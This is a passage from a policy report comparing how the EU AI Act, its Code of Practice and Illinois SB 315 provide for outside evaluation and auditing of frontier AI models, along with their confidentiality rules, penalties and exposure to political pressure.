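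The Commission later asked both companies for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes each company had made, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Every reported use of the powers so far has been a request for information, not a compulsory evaluation or a fine.

The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models shows what a legal right of access might add. Before enforcement began, a Commission spokesman said the EU would use the powers it would gain in August to get access to Mythos if needed, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU's cybersecurity agency got to test Mythos 5 in September. No one has reported that it used a legal demand, though the prospect of one may have helped. A legal demand would be less useful for Mythos 5.1, which is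 available only in the US, because the act applies to models that a company puts on the European market.

The Office also needs staff who can use the access. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question about its capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was expanding as enforcement began.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

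The AI Office will probably test few models itself, so most outside testing in Europe depends on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

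Signatories to the Code must have independent evaluators assess each model that may pose a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the developer must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

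A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe" to a model that has already complied with the Code. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article. It seems reasonable to use this exception for a smaller version of a model that outsiders tested a month earlier. But the developer makes the comparison, and a model can score the same as another and still behave worse in ways the benchmarks do not measure.

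The other exception applies when a developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. This may happen often, because few organisations can do the work and even METR has few staff to spare. A developer that approaches evaluators late in its release schedule could truthfully say it found none, so the AI Office would have to check when the search began as well as whether it failed.

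The Decoder reported that the Code's first draft called for the AI Office and outside evaluators to test models independently before deployment. The final version leaves the developer to find the evaluators. This means less work for the Office, but brings back the problem of companies choosing who examines them.

### What the AI Office must keep secret

Legal access does not give the public a right to the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the EU AI Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets and source code, ongoing investigations, public and national security, and classified information. The Commission may request only the data it strictly needs and must delete them when it no longer needs them. It can still issue warnings and share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement.

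The experts the Commission appoints are under similar confidentiality duties. METR published its own account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol. If it tested a model for the Commission, it would have stronger access but could not publish such an account.

The Commission makes the final decision on what is confidential once it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. A company can mark passages as confidential, but it must justify each claim and describe what it has removed. If the Commission disagrees, or sees an overriding interest in disclosure, it can release the information after giving notice. However, Article 92 does not require it to publish an evaluation.

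Campaigners can request records under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request is therefore more likely to reveal that an evaluation took place than what it found.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois relies on private auditors instead of government testers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first reaches that size, whichever is later.

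The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law's official text, sets three main conditions for an auditor:

- It must show competence, including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results.

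Illinois does not license or appoint auditors, so the developer chooses its own. An accounting firm that hires a few AI safety researchers might qualify as easily as METR. The law also leaves "financial interest" undefined. The term would presumably exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is unclear whether it would also exclude METR for its free model usage, or a consultancy that sells services built on the developer's models.

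An auditor can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site, forbid note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. The law does not mention access to the models. The audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework and the law's other requirements, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it closely.

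The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures, assess the company's internal controls, and list the auditors and their conflicts of interest. The company must publish its own summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

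The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the law permits the same redactions even then. Only the auditor and the company are therefore certain to have seen the complete report.

Other documents go to the state but not to the public. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. All developers of models above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois exempted these records from its freedom of information law, along with whistleblowers' reports and any unredacted audit reports or auditors' notes that the state obtains. From 2029 the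 agency must publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

In Illinois, a company that does not have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the first penalty would be at most 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's limit would be 3%. The Illinois penalty would hurt mainly through publicity. The law does not let the state send in its own testers if a company refuses the audit.

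### Comparison with New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also apply to large developers. Neither requires an audit, as Illinois does (Latham & Watkins, 2026). New York initially passed a similar requirement, according to the NYU centre, but it is not in the amended law.

| Law | Outside testing | Who receives results | What the public sees |
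|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Code calls for outside evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office | No guaranteed publication of results |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of the company's compliance, not a test of each model | Company, which sends the state a redacted copy | Redacted audit report and the company's summary |
| New York RAISE Act | No duty | State receives incident reports within 72 hours, but no audit | Company's safety framework and its account of any outside testing |
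| California SB 53 | No duty | State receives incident reports within 15 days, but no audit | Company's safety framework and its account of any outside testing |

Illinois requires a large developer to publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved before or when it makes a new model available to others. Under this rule, Google would have had to give some account of outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, five months before it told reporters. Calling the model "experimental" would not have delayed the duty, because the law counts any release to third parties for their use. Google could still have written that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

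### Objections from developers and campaigners

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. Trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source developers, according to Particle News. The complaint about standards has merit, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and no such standards are settled for AI safety. The concern about open-source developers is weaker, because the audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

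Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The act's exemption for testing before release gives some support to the second argument, since the Code asks for outside evaluation before the act clearly applies.

Campaigners mostly complain that Europe is too slow. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the act, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. In November three AI policy groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what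 companies declare about themselves. With 40 safety staff and more than 30 companies to question, the Office would struggle to verify those claims for every model.

### Withdrawal, redaction and political pressure

A legal duty to give access does the most to stop companies from withdrawing. Companies could have left METR's four-company assessment without anyone noticing, but one that refused the AI Office would risk a large fine, and its best way to avoid the duty would be to keep the model off the European market. Staying out of that market would be a large loss for a product meant for everyone, but a small one for a model like Mythos 5.1.

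Illinois law requires a company to hire an auditor each year but does not stop it from dropping a firm that wrote a harsh report. Auditors will therefore feel pressure to write favorable reports. Longer fixed terms, or having the state choose the auditors, would reduce that pressure.

Both the EU and Illinois still allow redaction. In the EU, the Commission can overrule a company's claims of secrecy but may publish nothing. In Illinois, the company redacts the report, and the auditor may be unable to comment on the cuts because the company can impose confidentiality. METR's October 2026 terms with Anthropic let METR say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, so on this point a voluntary agreement protects readers better than the law. Legislators could fix this by giving auditors the same right.

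Political interference is harder to remove. In June 2026, officials apparently stopped CAISI's reports with a phone call. They could not cancel an Illinois audit that way, because a statute requires it and private firms carry it out. But the attorney general could decline to sue a company that broke the law. The Trump administration also strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Congress could override those laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law lets a company comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. The voluntary US testing framework would not qualify.

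The Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, so a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could lead to tariffs on European exports. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model but cannot make the Office act. The Commission would also have trouble with a measure like the June 2026 order that barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer under such an order could not obey both governments and would probably withdraw the model from Europe until they settled the matter.
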